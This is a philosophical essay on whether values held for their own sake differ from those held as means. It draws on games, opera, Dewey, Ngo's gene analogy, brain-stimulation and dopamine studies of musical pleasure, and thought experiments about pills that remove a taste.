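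Now compare two versions of Kate:

1. She becomes a surgeon for prestige. If she stops caring about prestige, she loses her reason to be a surgeon.
2. She becomes a surgeon because she wanted something to aim at, and comes to care about surgery for itself. She no longer needs something to aim at, but this takes nothing away from her reason to operate.

Surgery depends on the continued existence of the end it was meant to serve only in the first case. A retired man who joins an opera society because he needs something to do is like Kate in the second case if he soon cares whether the new tenor can sing the part well. If he would be equally content playing bowls, the society is still only a means of keeping busy.

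One objection is that anyone who chooses something as a final end must think it good in itself, so his reason for choosing it is the same as his reason for pursuing it. Schmidtz answers that this is a doubtful claim about human psychology. He writes partly because he loves writing. Developing that love helped him get a job at a research university, and he may have known at the time that it would. He asks whether it is plausible that he will stop wanting to write when he retires.

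Another worry is that wanting to settle on a career comes to an end, but wanting things to live for never does. If so, perhaps Kate operates on people to have something to live for. Schmidtz replies that even this want can be satisfied, since a person may have so many projects that she should turn down another. The distinction between reasons suggests a simpler answer. Surgery gives Kate something to live for only because she cares about how the operation goes. If she cared about it merely as a way of having something to live for, it would not serve that purpose very well.

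Harry Frankfurt had made a closely related point in his 1992 essay *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, where he argued that final ends are extremely useful. On the familiar view he describes, a means is valuable because it is useful, and a final end need not be useful at all. Frankfurt reasoned that nothing a person does can be useful unless it serves some final end, so someone with no final ends would have nothing useful to do. He thought such a life would be empty and intolerably boring. People therefore have a reason to want final ends, because of what having them does for their lives. He also thought useful work can be worth doing for itself precisely because it is useful.

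Frankfurt denied that a person could begin with no ends and pick whichever would be most useful, because someone who didn't already care about something would have no way to compare possible ends. Schmidtz agrees but adds that the starting point need not last. A person might begin with a bare instinct to survive, look for things to live for because they strengthen the will to live, and eventually want to survive for the sake of those things. He compares the first instinct to a launching pad, which is no longer needed once the rocket has left it.

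A viewer can want to see an episode of a television series for its own sake without living for it. Frankfurt and Schmidtz are asking what gives a person something to live for, and by their standards a series is a rather poor final end, because the viewer only has to press a button and sit down. Schmidtz quotes Frankfurt's example of a person who could do great good merely by pressing a button. A life spent pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a lesser good that required complex and varied activity. Schmidtz makes a similar point about people who build model ships. They want the ship to be beautiful, but they would lose interest if it took only a moment to assemble.

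### Winning for the sake of the game

Games are unusual because players adopt an end for a reason and drop it when the game is over. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, C. Thi Nguyen (2019) starts from Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If a marathon runner mainly wanted to be at the finishing line, for example, she would take a taxi. Nguyen then distinguishes *achievement players*, who play to win or for what winning brings, from *striving players*, who take on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle.

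He offers his own racquetball games as evidence that striving players exist. He and his wife are evenly matched and have exciting games. If a professional offered free lessons to him but not his wife, an achievement player in his place would accept, but he might sensibly refuse because the lessons would spoil their games. He also describes "stupid games", which are fun only if people try to win and funniest when they fail. In one, everyone stumbles about with a paper bag on their head, pulling off other people's bags. The last person still wearing one wins, and the best part is watching how long he takes to realise it.

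Nguyen calls winning, for a striving player, a *disposable end*. The players of a new board game don't care about green tokens beforehand, spend two hours striving for them, and then put them all away in a plastic bag. While they play, they have to forget why they took up the end, as Sidgwick advised anyone who plays for pleasure to do. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that he kept lending him money to prolong the game. This was sensible if the boy wanted only the struggle, but nobody could become absorbed in a game while constantly checking that it was not about to finish.

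Nguyen argues that people acquire a new end here, rather than just concentrating on one they already had. He gives the example of a party where the host proposes charades because his guests are too shy to talk. The guests become keen to beat a team chosen at random. If the game makes them quarrel, they give it up, and winning then seems pointless. They don't feel they have sacrificed something valuable for the sake of peace, as they might if winning had mattered to them all along.

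A detective series works in a similar way. Before it starts, the viewer has no interest in who killed a fictional dentist. For fifty minutes she very much wants to know, and a week later she may have forgotten the name. A test like the free racquetball lessons shows what kind of want this is. If a friend offers to tell her the answer during the opening titles, she will refuse, although it would give her exactly what she is about to want. The writer has supplied her with a goal, much as a game designer does. (Nguyen has made a related claim about art, that people try to understand works correctly for the sake of the delightful effort of understanding them.)

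Camp, commenting on Nguyen, observes that disposable ends are common outside games. People take up knitting, kickboxing or cooking for their health or to meet others, and could drop the hobby without much damage to their values or their sense of who they are.

I think winning is not a terminal value for a striving player, even while the game lasts. Nguyen says only that winning must be *something like* a final end, and he points out that the reasons still form a chain. The player can say that she moved her bishop because she wants to win, and that she wants to win because she is playing for fun. She puts the later reasons out of her mind during the game, but she still has them, and she gives up when the game stops being fun.

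The lawyer's love of opera no longer depends on the partner, so he keeps going after the partner leaves. A striving player's interest in winning also began as a means, but it still depends on the reason for adopting it, which is why the guests stop trying to win once charades becomes unpleasant. An end that someone adopts for a reason can therefore be terminal, provided it no longer depends on that reason.

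A person can have some ends only if they become independent in this way. Nguyen contrasts relaxing with love. A man can absorb himself in a jigsaw and forget that he is doing it to relax, and nothing is wrong if relaxation was his purpose throughout. But a man who devotes himself to a woman purely for his own pleasure does not love her, even if he completely forgets his purpose. Loving an opera may be more like loving a person than like relaxing. The calculating lawyer will not convince the partner until he stops calculating about *Tosca*.

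### Dewey's burning houses

The lawyer's history might suggest that the line between means and ends was never very clear. The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that ends and means form a continuum. He borrowed Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork, in which a house burns down with some pigs inside. The owners burn their fingers touching the pigs, lick their fingers and are delighted by the taste. After that, whenever they want pork, they build a house, put pigs in it and burn it down.

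Dewey remarked that burning down a house to roast pork would not be absurd if an end had its value apart from the means, since the pork is delicious and the fire does produce it. People can see that the plan is ridiculous only because they judge the end and the means together. He also argued that whatever people achieve becomes a condition of what happens next, so an end is always a means as well.

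Both observations are true, but neither shows that the distinction is confused. In the decision model, "pork and no house" is a different outcome from "pork and a house". The owners can value the taste for its own sake and still should stop burning houses, because they also value having somewhere to live. As for the second observation, an evening at the opera has effects, such as tiredness the next morning, that are not the lawyer's reason for going.

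Dewey has a better argument, which is that people usually work out what they want as they find out what is possible and what it would involve, rather than starting with a finished end and then looking for means. A couple sit down wanting only "something to watch". They reject a war film because it lasts three hours, look at two trailers, and discover that they want a comedy set in Naples. The decision model leaves this process out. The lawyer had no settled attitude to opera for the model to include until he had sat through a good deal of it.

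Even so, Dewey kept a distinction very close to the one he seems to attack. In *Art as Experience* (1934), he separated means that remain outside the result from means that become part of it. People sometimes travel only to arrive and would gladly skip the journey, but at other times they travel for the pleasure of moving about and looking at things. This is the difference between an ordinary means and a constitutive one. Dewey opposed the idea that each activity belongs permanently in one category, and the lawyer's subscription supports that objection.

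### Genes that other genes depend on

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has recently argued that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. He imagines sorting genes the same way. Instrumental genes would help an organism reproduce, and terminal genes would be the ones it passes down for their own sake. One might pick the genes for chlorophyll in plants as the terminal ones, because they rarely change. The theory would then correctly predict that other genes evolve in ways that help pass on the chlorophyll genes.

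But there are no terminal genes. The genes for chlorophyll evolved early, and so many later ones came to rely on them that evolution cannot easily find a way to replace them. Ngo thinks that human values grow in a similar way:

1. A child starts with a few early values.
2. She develops strategies for achieving them.
3. Some of the strategies harden into goals, which give rise to strategies of their own.
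4. We can describe the result fully by saying which goals have power over which others, and which are easiest to replace.
5. So we do not need to add that some of the goals are terminal.

On this view, the lawyer's love of opera began as a strategy and became a goal in itself. He now has strategies for pursuing that goal, such as learning Italian, and in ten years he may care about Italian more than opera.

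Critics object to the comparison itself because evolution does not value anything. If any part of it behaves like an agent with an end, they argue, the best candidate may be the individual gene, which can spread even at the expense of other genes in the same body. That is a fair point about biology, but Ngo could leave out the genes and keep steps (1) to (5).

A more important reply is that only instrumental goals lose their justification when a belief changes. Someone who eats spinach only for his health has no reason to continue if he learns that it does him no good, but someone who likes the taste still has one. An instrumental goal can also be based on a false belief in a way that a liking for chocolate cannot. The test of changing a belief relies on the same idea and has the same exceptions.

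Ngo can answer that a man who has eaten spinach for twenty years may still want it after he hears the news. That is possible, but the obvious description is that he used to want spinach for his health and now wants it for itself. Step (3) is hard to state without the distinction between instrumental and terminal values. When Ngo says that a strategy hardens into a goal, he seems to mean that a person no longer wants it only for what it achieves.

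Another reply is that many people never come to love their jobs. They stack shelves or process invoices for forty years because they need the money, and don't miss the work when they retire. If strategies became ends whenever people relied on them for long enough, such cases would be rare. Ngo did not claim that every strategy becomes an end, so these jobs do not refute him, but he needs to explain why this happens more often with going to the opera than with processing invoices. Means-ends fusion offers part of an explanation, since wages arrive at the end of the month and many other jobs would supply them. The rest is probably that opera is more enjoyable.

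People also love some things the first time they encounter them. A girl wanders into a room where someone is playing the cello and wants to hear it again the next day. The cello served no purpose she already had, so her new end did not begin as a means. Ngo might reply that the cello satisfied an early value, such as a liking for melody. But then hearing the cello is a constitutive means to that value, and his explanation of her love of it doesn't involve a strategy hardening into an end.

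His most interesting proposal is to use "hard to replace" instead of "terminal", but the two don't always go together. The viewer's salary is very hard to replace, because her rent, holidays and television all depend on it, yet she wants it only for what it buys. She watches her series for its own sake, but it is easy to replace. When it finishes, she will miss it for a few days and start another, and nothing else in her life will have to change. A map of which goals depend on which others would put the salary near the centre and the series at the edge, but it would not show that the series is the one she values for its own sake.

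## Changing what people enjoy with drugs and brain stimulation

The lawyer took three years to learn to love opera, but researchers have tried to change people's enjoyment of music in an afternoon, by giving them a pill or holding a magnetic coil against their heads. If a pill can weaken a taste, it may seem that the taste was never really a terminal goal. Most of the experiments concern music, so there is less evidence about films and novels.

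### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that liking something and wanting it come from different processes in the brain, though someone who enjoys a song usually wants to hear it again. *Liking* is the pleasure a thing gives. *Wanting*, in his sense, is a pull towards getting it, which can act on people even when they expect no pleasure from it and haven't decided to pursue it. A smoker wants a cigarette without liking it if he stopped enjoying cigarettes years ago but still reaches for one when he sees a lighter.

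Berridge first drew the distinction between wanting and liking from experiments on rats. A rat that tastes sugar licks its lips, much as a human baby does. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in some rats' brains. These rats no longer ate, but they still licked their lips when someone put sugar in their mouths, so they apparently still liked the taste but no longer wanted food.

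Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, cites similar evidence from people. Levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, does not make ordinary people report more pleasure. The size of the dopamine surge from levodopa or amphetamine is a good predictor of how much more of the drug people want, but a poor predictor of how much they like it.

Researchers can measure wanting and liking separately by asking about them at different moments. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, volunteers said how much they wanted chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm, and squeezed a handle to get it. After receiving it, they said how much they liked it, while electrodes recorded their facial muscle activity.

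Wanting and liking do not correspond to instrumental and terminal value. People can want, in Berridge's sense, something they value as a means, such as money, as easily as something they value for itself, such as a song.

### Magnetic stimulation

A magnetic coil held against the scalp can induce currents in the part of the brain beneath it. Mas-Herrero, Dagher and Zatorre (2017), in *Modulating musical reward sensitivity up and down with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, aimed one at an area behind the left side of the forehead. This area has connections to the striatum, a deeper region that responds to rewards. Inverse puts the number of participants at 17. Each of them came three times:

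- On one visit, the researchers gave two-second trains of pulses with pauses between them, which excites the area.
- On another, they gave the same number of pulses in an unbroken 40-second run, which inhibits it.
- On a third, they held the coil at right angles to the head, as a sham.

After each treatment, the participants heard 45-second excerpts from five of their own favourite songs and ten songs from the Canadian charts. As they listened, they held down one of four keys to show whether they felt neutral, slight pleasure, strong pleasure or a "chill", the shiver that some people get from music. They could then bid $0, $0.99, $1.29 or $2 for each chart song, out of an allowance of $6 a visit. Each song had a hidden price. At the end of the visit, the researchers picked three songs at random, and anyone whose bid matched or beat the price got the song and paid the bid. Participants kept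 any money they did not spend, so bidding for a song they did not care about could cost them money.

Compared with the sham, exciting the area raised the pleasure ratings, the skin's electrical response (a sign of emotional arousal) and the bids, while inhibiting it lowered all three. Mas-Herrero and colleagues treat the ratings as a measure of liking and the bids as a measure of wanting, and by these measures the stimulation changed both. But people probably bid more for a song they have just enjoyed more, so the stimulation may have changed the bids only by changing how much people liked the songs.

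The group got the same result in *Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of Reward Signals in Music-Induced Pleasure with TMS* (2021), with 17 people whose brains they also scanned. Changes in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, predicted changes in both pleasure and motivation. Simonetto-Rizk, Lui and colleagues (2026) reported preliminary results from 24 people who listened to piano excerpts in *Causal mechanisms linking the reward system to sleep-dependent memory consolidation*. The listeners found the excerpts more pleasant after excitatory than after inhibitory stimulation. The researchers describe no sham session, which makes it harder to tell whether excitatory stimulation raised the pleasure or inhibitory stimulation lowered it.

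Massetti, Lega and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Brain Stimulation on Musical Taste*, found no effect with a different method. They passed a weak electric current through the same frontal area of 22 students for 20 minutes. The students rated short pieces of music from 0 to 100 before and after the current, and did the same on another day with a sham current. Their average rating fell from 52 to 50 whether or not the current was real. The Bayes factor for an effect of the current on this change was 0.18, which means the data were between five and six times as likely if the current had no effect.

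This null result does not contradict the magnetic studies outright. Massetti and colleagues used seven-second excerpts without singing, a third of them atonal, and measured only liking. Students who felt little about a short excerpt of atonal flute music may not have had much enjoyment for the current to increase.

A 2013 experiment suggested that exciting the frontal cortex makes people respond more to rewards, but Hadden, Penny and colleagues' *Pre-frontal stimulation does not reliably increase reward responsiveness* (2023) reports a later attempt that did not confirm this. The coil also probably affects more than the enjoyment of music, so someone who enjoys music less after such a treatment might also enjoy food less. *Anhedonia across borders*, a review, describes a trial with 41 men in which inhibiting the same area weakened their emotional responses to other kinds of positive stimuli.

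### Drugs that act on dopamine

In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 healthy people levodopa, risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) and a lactose placebo on separate days. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased the pleasure people took in music and their motivation to hear it, and risperidone reduced both.

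In the UB Institute of Neuroscience's *Dopamine Modulates Reward Experiences Elicited by Music*, participants listened to their favourite songs and to ten others, by singers such as Katy Perry and Alejandro Sanz, in sessions at least a week apart. They said how much of their own money they would pay for each song, and were willing to spend more on levodopa than on risperidone. Risperidone also made it harder for them to feel chills.

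So Ferreri's team, like Mas-Herrero's, found changes in both liking and wanting. This counts against Berridge's view, which implies that levodopa should have affected only wanting. *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood* fits his view better, since it found that healthy volunteers felt no more cheerful after taking levodopa. But someone's general mood might stay the same while she enjoys a particular song more.

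Ferreri suggests that dopamine plays a different role in abstract pleasures such as music than it does in food. This may be partly right, because much of the pleasure of a song comes from anticipation, as when a listener enjoys knowing that the chorus is coming. If dopamine strengthens that anticipation, it could make the song more pleasant without acting on liking directly. This explanation doesn't apply to sugar that an experimenter has already put in a rat's mouth. Risperidone is also not specific to dopamine. It acts on serotonin too and makes many people drowsy, which may reduce their enjoyment of most things.

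Levodopa increased musical pleasure in Ferreri's experiment, but she was cautious about the result. She told PsyPost that her team was not looking for a "magic pill", and that the study does not show that taking dopamine will increase anyone's musical pleasure. A single dose in a laboratory is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who took the drug every day. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (2026) adds brain scans of one type of dopamine receptor, but it compared music with silence, so other exciting sounds might have had the same effect.

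### Blocking the brain's opioids

On Berridge's view, liking depends more on the brain's own opioids than on dopamine. Naltrexone, an addiction treatment, blocks the receptors these opioids act on. In *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids* (2017), Mallik, Chanda and Levitin gave people naltrexone on one day and a placebo on another, without telling them which was which, and measured their responses to music. Naltrexone weakened both their positive and negative emotions.

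This looks like a change in liking, but it hardly removes a taste. Someone who no longer feels sad at a sad song or cheerful at a cheerful one has become less emotional about music in both directions. It may also be hard to enjoy anything while feeling ill. Mallik and colleagues had argued that 50 milligrams was the lowest effective dose, but when other researchers tried it in a pilot for *Music-Induced Analgesia in Healthy Participants Is Associated With Expected Pain Levels*, it caused participants substantial discomfort. Anyone who feels queasy on one of the two days can also guess that they didn't take the placebo that day.

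The second group used 25 milligrams and found that music's pain relief did not depend on opioids or dopamine. The relief varied with how much pain people expected to feel. The two findings concern different effects, since a song might relieve pain by distracting someone who takes little pleasure in it. The lower dose might also have been too weak, although others have suggested that 50 milligrams is far more than is needed to block the receptors.

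Brain scans offer some indirect support for a link between opioids and musical pleasure. In *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025), researchers injected people with a tracer that attaches to opioid receptors. More of it attached while they listened to music they enjoyed, and the amount in the nucleus accumbens was correlated with the number of chills they felt. The researchers take this as a sign that the brain was releasing opioids. This is slightly puzzling because the brain's own opioids should compete with the tracer for receptors, so less of it should attach. The researchers also did not alter opioid activity, so the study cannot show that opioids cause the pleasure.

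### People who get nothing from music

Some people have never enjoyed music, even without a drug blocking their enjoyment. Psychologists call this condition *musical anhedonia*. In 2014, Mas-Herrero and others reported that people with it can respond normally to winning money, so they don't have a general problem with rewards.

*White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes an extreme case, a person known as BW. On a questionnaire about the rewards of music, BW scored −9, nearly six standard deviations below the average of 50. On another questionnaire, about physical pleasures, BW's answers indicated a lack of pleasure for 91 per cent of the items about sound, compared with 20 per cent for other people. For items unrelated to sound, the figures were 22 and 17 per cent.

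BW evidently lacks the liking, but may still respond to music in other ways. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia* (2025) reports that people with the condition feel the urge to tap their feet to music as much as anyone. Perhaps they can still enjoy music when they are dancing to it.

A person can also lose the enjoyment of music later in life. According to *Brain disorders and the biological role of music*, damage to particular parts of the brain can impair emotional responses to music specifically, so someone can lose this pleasure and keep others. But these injuries don't give doctors a way to remove the pleasure deliberately, and researchers do not agree on which areas are responsible for musical anhedonia. These patients also lose the enjoyment of music as a whole, and nobody has described a stroke that ended a person's enjoyment of one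 composer but not another.

### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

The closest case to adding a single taste happened by accident. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, when he was 59, surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain, aimed at the nucleus accumbens and powered by battery-run stimulators under his collarbones. His anxiety and obsessions eased within six weeks. Within six months, with the help of therapy, his score on a standard scale had fallen from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

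Mr B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and especially the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and played almost nothing else for years without getting tired of it. He paced as he listened, feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

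By his own account, both his liking and his wanting had changed. Mantione and colleagues consider several explanations:

- The nucleus accumbens may itself encode which music a person prefers.
- The current may have changed how it works with other parts of the brain that follow rhythm and pitch. Mr B. said that Cash's rhythm and low voice were what gripped him.
- He may have developed a new obsession. They reject this, because he listened for pleasure and felt no distress if something prevented him.
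- He may have liked Cash because the songs suited his new confidence. He said himself that Johnny Cash seemed to go together with the stimulation.

The return of his old tastes when the stimulators stopped is the best evidence that the current mattered, but it does little to help us choose between these explanations. The last explanation would also predict that return if he became less confident without the current. Nobody planned the interruptions or hid them from him, and the report includes no ratings of songs with the current on and off.

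Mr B. had been receiving stimulation for months before he heard the song, which suggests that the stimulation alone did not produce his new taste. It may have made him more open to music, so that he came to love what he then heard on the radio. If the station had been playing Elvis Presley that afternoon, he might have become an Elvis fan instead.

The effects of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, may last longer than those of one levodopa pill, but they are less specific. In *Changes in music-evoked emotion and ventral striatal functional connectivity after psilocybin therapy*, patients with depression felt less sadness and more peace when they listened to music after treatment. They also became better able to feel pleasure in general, an improvement that lasted for up to three months. This broader change is unsurprising, since the patients were recovering from depression.

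No one has shown how to permanently remove a single taste without affecting the others. If the viewer wanted to stop enjoying detective series but still enjoy comedies, no existing treatment would do this.

### Why a taste that can change may still be an end

Suppose that someone does develop such a treatment. One might argue as follows:

1. A drug can take away a person's enjoyment of music.
2. What a person values for its own sake lies too deep for a drug to take away.
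3. So she never valued the enjoyment of music for its own sake.

The case for (2) is weak. Severe depression can leave a mother unable to feel anything for her baby, and nobody concludes that she had loved the child only as a means to something else. In the decision model, the number that an agent assigns to an outcome can be easy or hard to change.

Instrumental values vary just as much in how easily they change. A teacher could end the viewer's hope of learning Danish from subtitles with a few words, but almost nothing would end her wish for a salary.

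Participants in Ferreri's experiment also played a game in which they could win or lose money. The UB Institute of Neuroscience says that the results were similar to those for music, with more emotional arousal under levodopa and less under risperidone. Money is the standard example of something people want as a means. If the same drugs alter people's responses to both money and songs, we can't tell whether people value something as a means or an end just because a drug alters their response to it.

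A hedonist can argue that risperidone did not change what listeners valued for its own sake, even though it presumably left their beliefs about what songs lead to unchanged. On this view, listeners wanted pleasure all along, and they bid less for a song because the drug made it a less reliable source of pleasure, just as people pay less for an umbrella with a hole in it.

Some invented numbers show why her bids cannot settle the matter. Suppose that keeping her money is worth 0.4 to her.

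| What she wants | Song, after placebo | Song, after risperidone | Keeping the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| To enjoy this song, which she values less after the drug | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Only pleasure, worth 1, which the song is now less likely to give | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.4 |

In both cases she buys the song after placebo and keeps her money after risperidone. A larger sample would make the change in her bids more certain, but the result would still fit both rows equally well.

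Antoni Rodríguez-Fornells, who led the research group, said that whether people enjoy a piece of music, want to hear it again and are willing to pay for it "all depends on the released dopamine". Even if he is right, dopamine is a cause of the enjoyment, as natural selection may be, and not the purpose of putting on a record. Mr B. knew that his new taste had something to do with the electrodes, but he still listened to Johnny Cash because the songs moved him. A love of music can be a terminal goal whether it began with brain stimulation or with a senior partner.

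## What it shows if you would take a pill to lose a taste

No existing treatment would remove the viewer's taste for detective series and leave her other tastes alone, but she can ask what she would do if one existed. Suppose a pill would permanently remove her desire to spend evenings with films and series. It costs nothing and has no side effects. Her answer might seem to settle whether those evenings are a terminal value:

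1. If someone values a thing for its own sake, she would not gladly stop wanting it.
2. The viewer would gladly stop wanting her evenings of films and series.
3. So she does not value them for their own sake.

There is some reason to accept (1). People tend to bring about what they want, and they usually stop trying when they stop wanting it. A father who loves his daughter would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to her, however content it left him, and his refusal suggests that he does not love her for the sake of contentment. Similar reasoning leads people to expect goal-directed agents to protect their goals. Someone who trusts the test may also want to conclude the converse, that anyone who refuses the pill has a terminal value.

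### Two people who give the wrong answers

A retired teacher loves films for their own sake, and also wants to write a history of his village. An evening watching a film is worth 4 units to him, and an evening working on the history is worth 6. Every morning he resolves to write that evening, but he always watches a film instead.

The teacher needs a pill because his preference reverses during the day. An agent in the decision model wouldn't need one, because it would simply write the history. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes how such reversals happen. People care less about rewards that are further off, and a given delay makes the most difference when the reward is close. They therefore prefer the larger, later reward from a distance, but switch to the smaller one when it is about to arrive. The teacher takes the pill because he decides at breakfast, when he still prefers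 6 to 4.

The second person has just moved to a new town. Films bore him, but his new friends talk about them every Friday, and those conversations are worth 7 to him. If he lost the desire to watch, he would have nothing to say on Fridays and would gain only a free evening worth 3, so he refuses the pill.

| | Keeps the desire | Loses the desire | Takes the pill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Film: 4 | Village history: 6 | Yes |
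| Newcomer | Talk with friends: 7 | Free evening: 3 | No |

The test gives the wrong result both times. The teacher values films terminally but takes the pill, and the newcomer values them only as a means but refuses it. A commenter called Alicorn made the general point in a discussion of similar pills under erratio's (2010) blog post *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness*. She was considering Charlie, a depressed man who cares about not being deluded. Whether anyone could persuade him to take a pill that goes against this value depends on what else he cares about, such as a family that his depression harms.

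The teacher's answer shows roughly how much he values films compared with what they displace, since he would have refused the pill if the history had been worth only 3. But he would have given the same answer if films had been worth 4 to him only as a way of getting to sleep.

It is also rather unclear what the pill would do to the newcomer. He wants to watch films because he wants to talk to his friends and believes that watching will let him join in. If the pill leaves both the desire and the belief alone, he will want to watch a film again when he thinks of Friday's conversation. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophical paper about changing desires, lists desiring the means to one's ends among the plausible requirements of coherence. So the pill would either stop working as soon as he thought about his friends or leave him incoherent. The teacher has no further purpose that would give him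 a reason to want films again, though he might fall in love with them as he did the first time. So it may be more useful to ask whether a desire would come straight back than whether someone would be glad to lose it.

### Holding everything else equal

The obvious repair is to make sure that the pill changes nothing except the desire and the viewing. The teacher has to imagine that the history will get written either way, and the newcomer that he will enjoy his Fridays just as much without having seen the films. (Suppose the free evenings are worth nothing extra to him.)

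| | Refuses the pill | Takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the history written either way | 4 + 6 = 10 | 6 |
| Newcomer, with the same conversations either way | 7 | 7 |

Now the teacher refuses and the newcomer does not care, which is the right result for both. The viewer's colleague needed the same correction when he asked whether she would still watch a series that did not relax her.

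Holding everything equal is harder when the pill also gives the viewer a new taste. Suppose it replaces her love of detective series with an equally strong love of chess, which she can satisfy just as easily. Yu's *Hidden Desires* discusses a problem of this kind for the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. That view apparently implies that, as far as her own interests go, she should be neutral between satisfying a desire she has and swapping it for an equally strong one that she then satisfies. Dale Dorsey's example is Faith, a pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests. She could take them, or take a pill that makes her prefer to remain a pilot on Earth. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be less prudent.

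The viewer may feel differently about her series from the way Faith feels about space, and not mind the swap. She could still want to enjoy the series for its own sake, and not just as one way of getting satisfaction. A woman invited to two good dinners may not mind which she goes to, but she isn't going to either as a means to having a desire satisfied. She wants good company and good food, and both dinners offer them. Similarly, the viewer may think that chess and detective series are both worth enjoying for their own sakes and that a life has room for only so many enthusiasms.

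### Wanting something only for as long as one wants it

The repaired test still assumes that anyone who wants a thing for its own sake also wants to go on wanting it. Parfit gives a reason to doubt this. He says some desires are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". For example, he may now want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to swim then. If he no longer wants to by then, he loses nothing by not swimming.

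Parfit's swimmer wants to swim on the condition that he still wants to. This has little to do with whether the swim is a means. People want a means on the condition that it will have certain effects, and the swimmer isn't counting on any. Whether people want something as a means or as an end, they may or may not want it on the condition that their desire for it lasts.

| | Wanted only if the desire lasts | Wanted even if the desire does not last |
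|---|---|---|
| For its own sake | A swim by moonlight | The survival of Venice |
| As a means | A lift to the cinema on Saturday | An alarm at six tomorrow |

A woman who arranges a lift to the cinema has no use for it if she no longer wants to see the film. But a man who sets his alarm for six wants it to ring then, even though he knows he will want it to stop. In Parfit's own example, he wants Venice to be saved even if he later stops caring about it.

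Parfit also explains that many desires are conditional in this way because we often expect to be satisfied if they are fulfilled, or distressed if they are not. Once the desire has gone, neither will happen. Most desires for entertainment are like this. The viewer wants to see the new season in March, but if she has lost interest by then, she is unlikely to feel that she owes it to her former self to watch it.

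So (1) is false. The viewer can want to watch for no further purpose and still not mind if one day she stops wanting to. Suppose that in the decision model, when she wants to watch, watching is worth 4 and missing the episode is worth 0. The model must also include a value for an evening when she neither wants to watch nor watches, and her present desire does not determine it. If she sets it at 4, she will not mind losing the taste, and if she sets it at 0, she will refuse the pill, but in both cases she can want tonight's episode for its own sake.

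Those two viewers differ a bit like a hungry man and a gourmet. The hungry man wants lunch, but would happily skip it if his hunger passed. The gourmet has booked dinner for eight o'clock and would be furious if someone slipped him an appetite suppressant at seven, because he needs an appetite to enjoy the meal. A viewer who wants films to remain one of the pleasures of her life is like the gourmet. She has what Parfit calls a *global* preference, which is about a part of her life as a whole. It gives her a reason, which the other viewer lacks, to refuse the pill.

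A person might not mind losing even an unconditional desire. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. He comes to want strongly that she succeed, whether or not he still cares, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will soon fade. Since he can do nothing to help her, losing the desire won't change her chances. The woman who left money to preserve a silent film is in the same position once she has signed the will, because the archive would still get the money if she took a pill that ended her interest in cinema.

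### The viewer who wishes she did not want to watch

Some people would want to lose a taste. At half past eleven, the viewer wants to see another episode but wishes she didn't. Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of this state in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Her desire to watch is a *first-order* desire, and her wish to be rid of it is a *second-order* desire because its object is another desire. In *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, Levine gives the example of wanting a chocolate chip cookie but wishing that he didn't.

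Frankfurt thought people can do this because they can observe their own minds from a distance. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) describes how we notice what we feel and then approve or disapprove of it. Usually we also want some of our desires, and not others, to move us to act. Frankfurt called this kind of want a *second-order volition*. MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. Not every second-order desire is a volition, though. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what it is like to crave the drug, but does not want the craving to make him take any.

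Frankfurt distinguished three drug addicts:

- The *unwilling addict* wants the drug and also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug, as Pomona College puts it, his will is not the will that he wants to have.
- The *willing addict* is just as addicted but is happy to be moved by his craving. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, explains that on Frankfurt's view he acts freely but still lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants the desire he acts on.
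- The *wanton* may have the same conflicting desires as the unwilling addict, but he has no preference about which of them wins.

The viewer at half past eleven resembles the unwilling addict. She would probably take the pill if someone offered it, but that doesn't show that she wants the episode only as a means. Whether someone endorses a desire is a separate question from whether they want its object as an end. The unwilling addict may want the drug for its own sake and be troubled by how much he wants it. People can also endorse a desire for a means, as when a student wants to want to concentrate because he has an exam.

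Disowned tastes also cause trouble for the repaired test. Suppose a professor of literature adores a reality show about estate agents. It takes up no time that he needs, nobody knows about it, and he watches it for no reason except that he enjoys it. He still thinks that a person like him ought not to enjoy such rubbish. He would take the pill with everything else equal, because he objects to the taste itself. (Embarrassment in front of other people would be a side effect, and we could hold that fixed, but his embarrassment in front of himself is harder to remove.)

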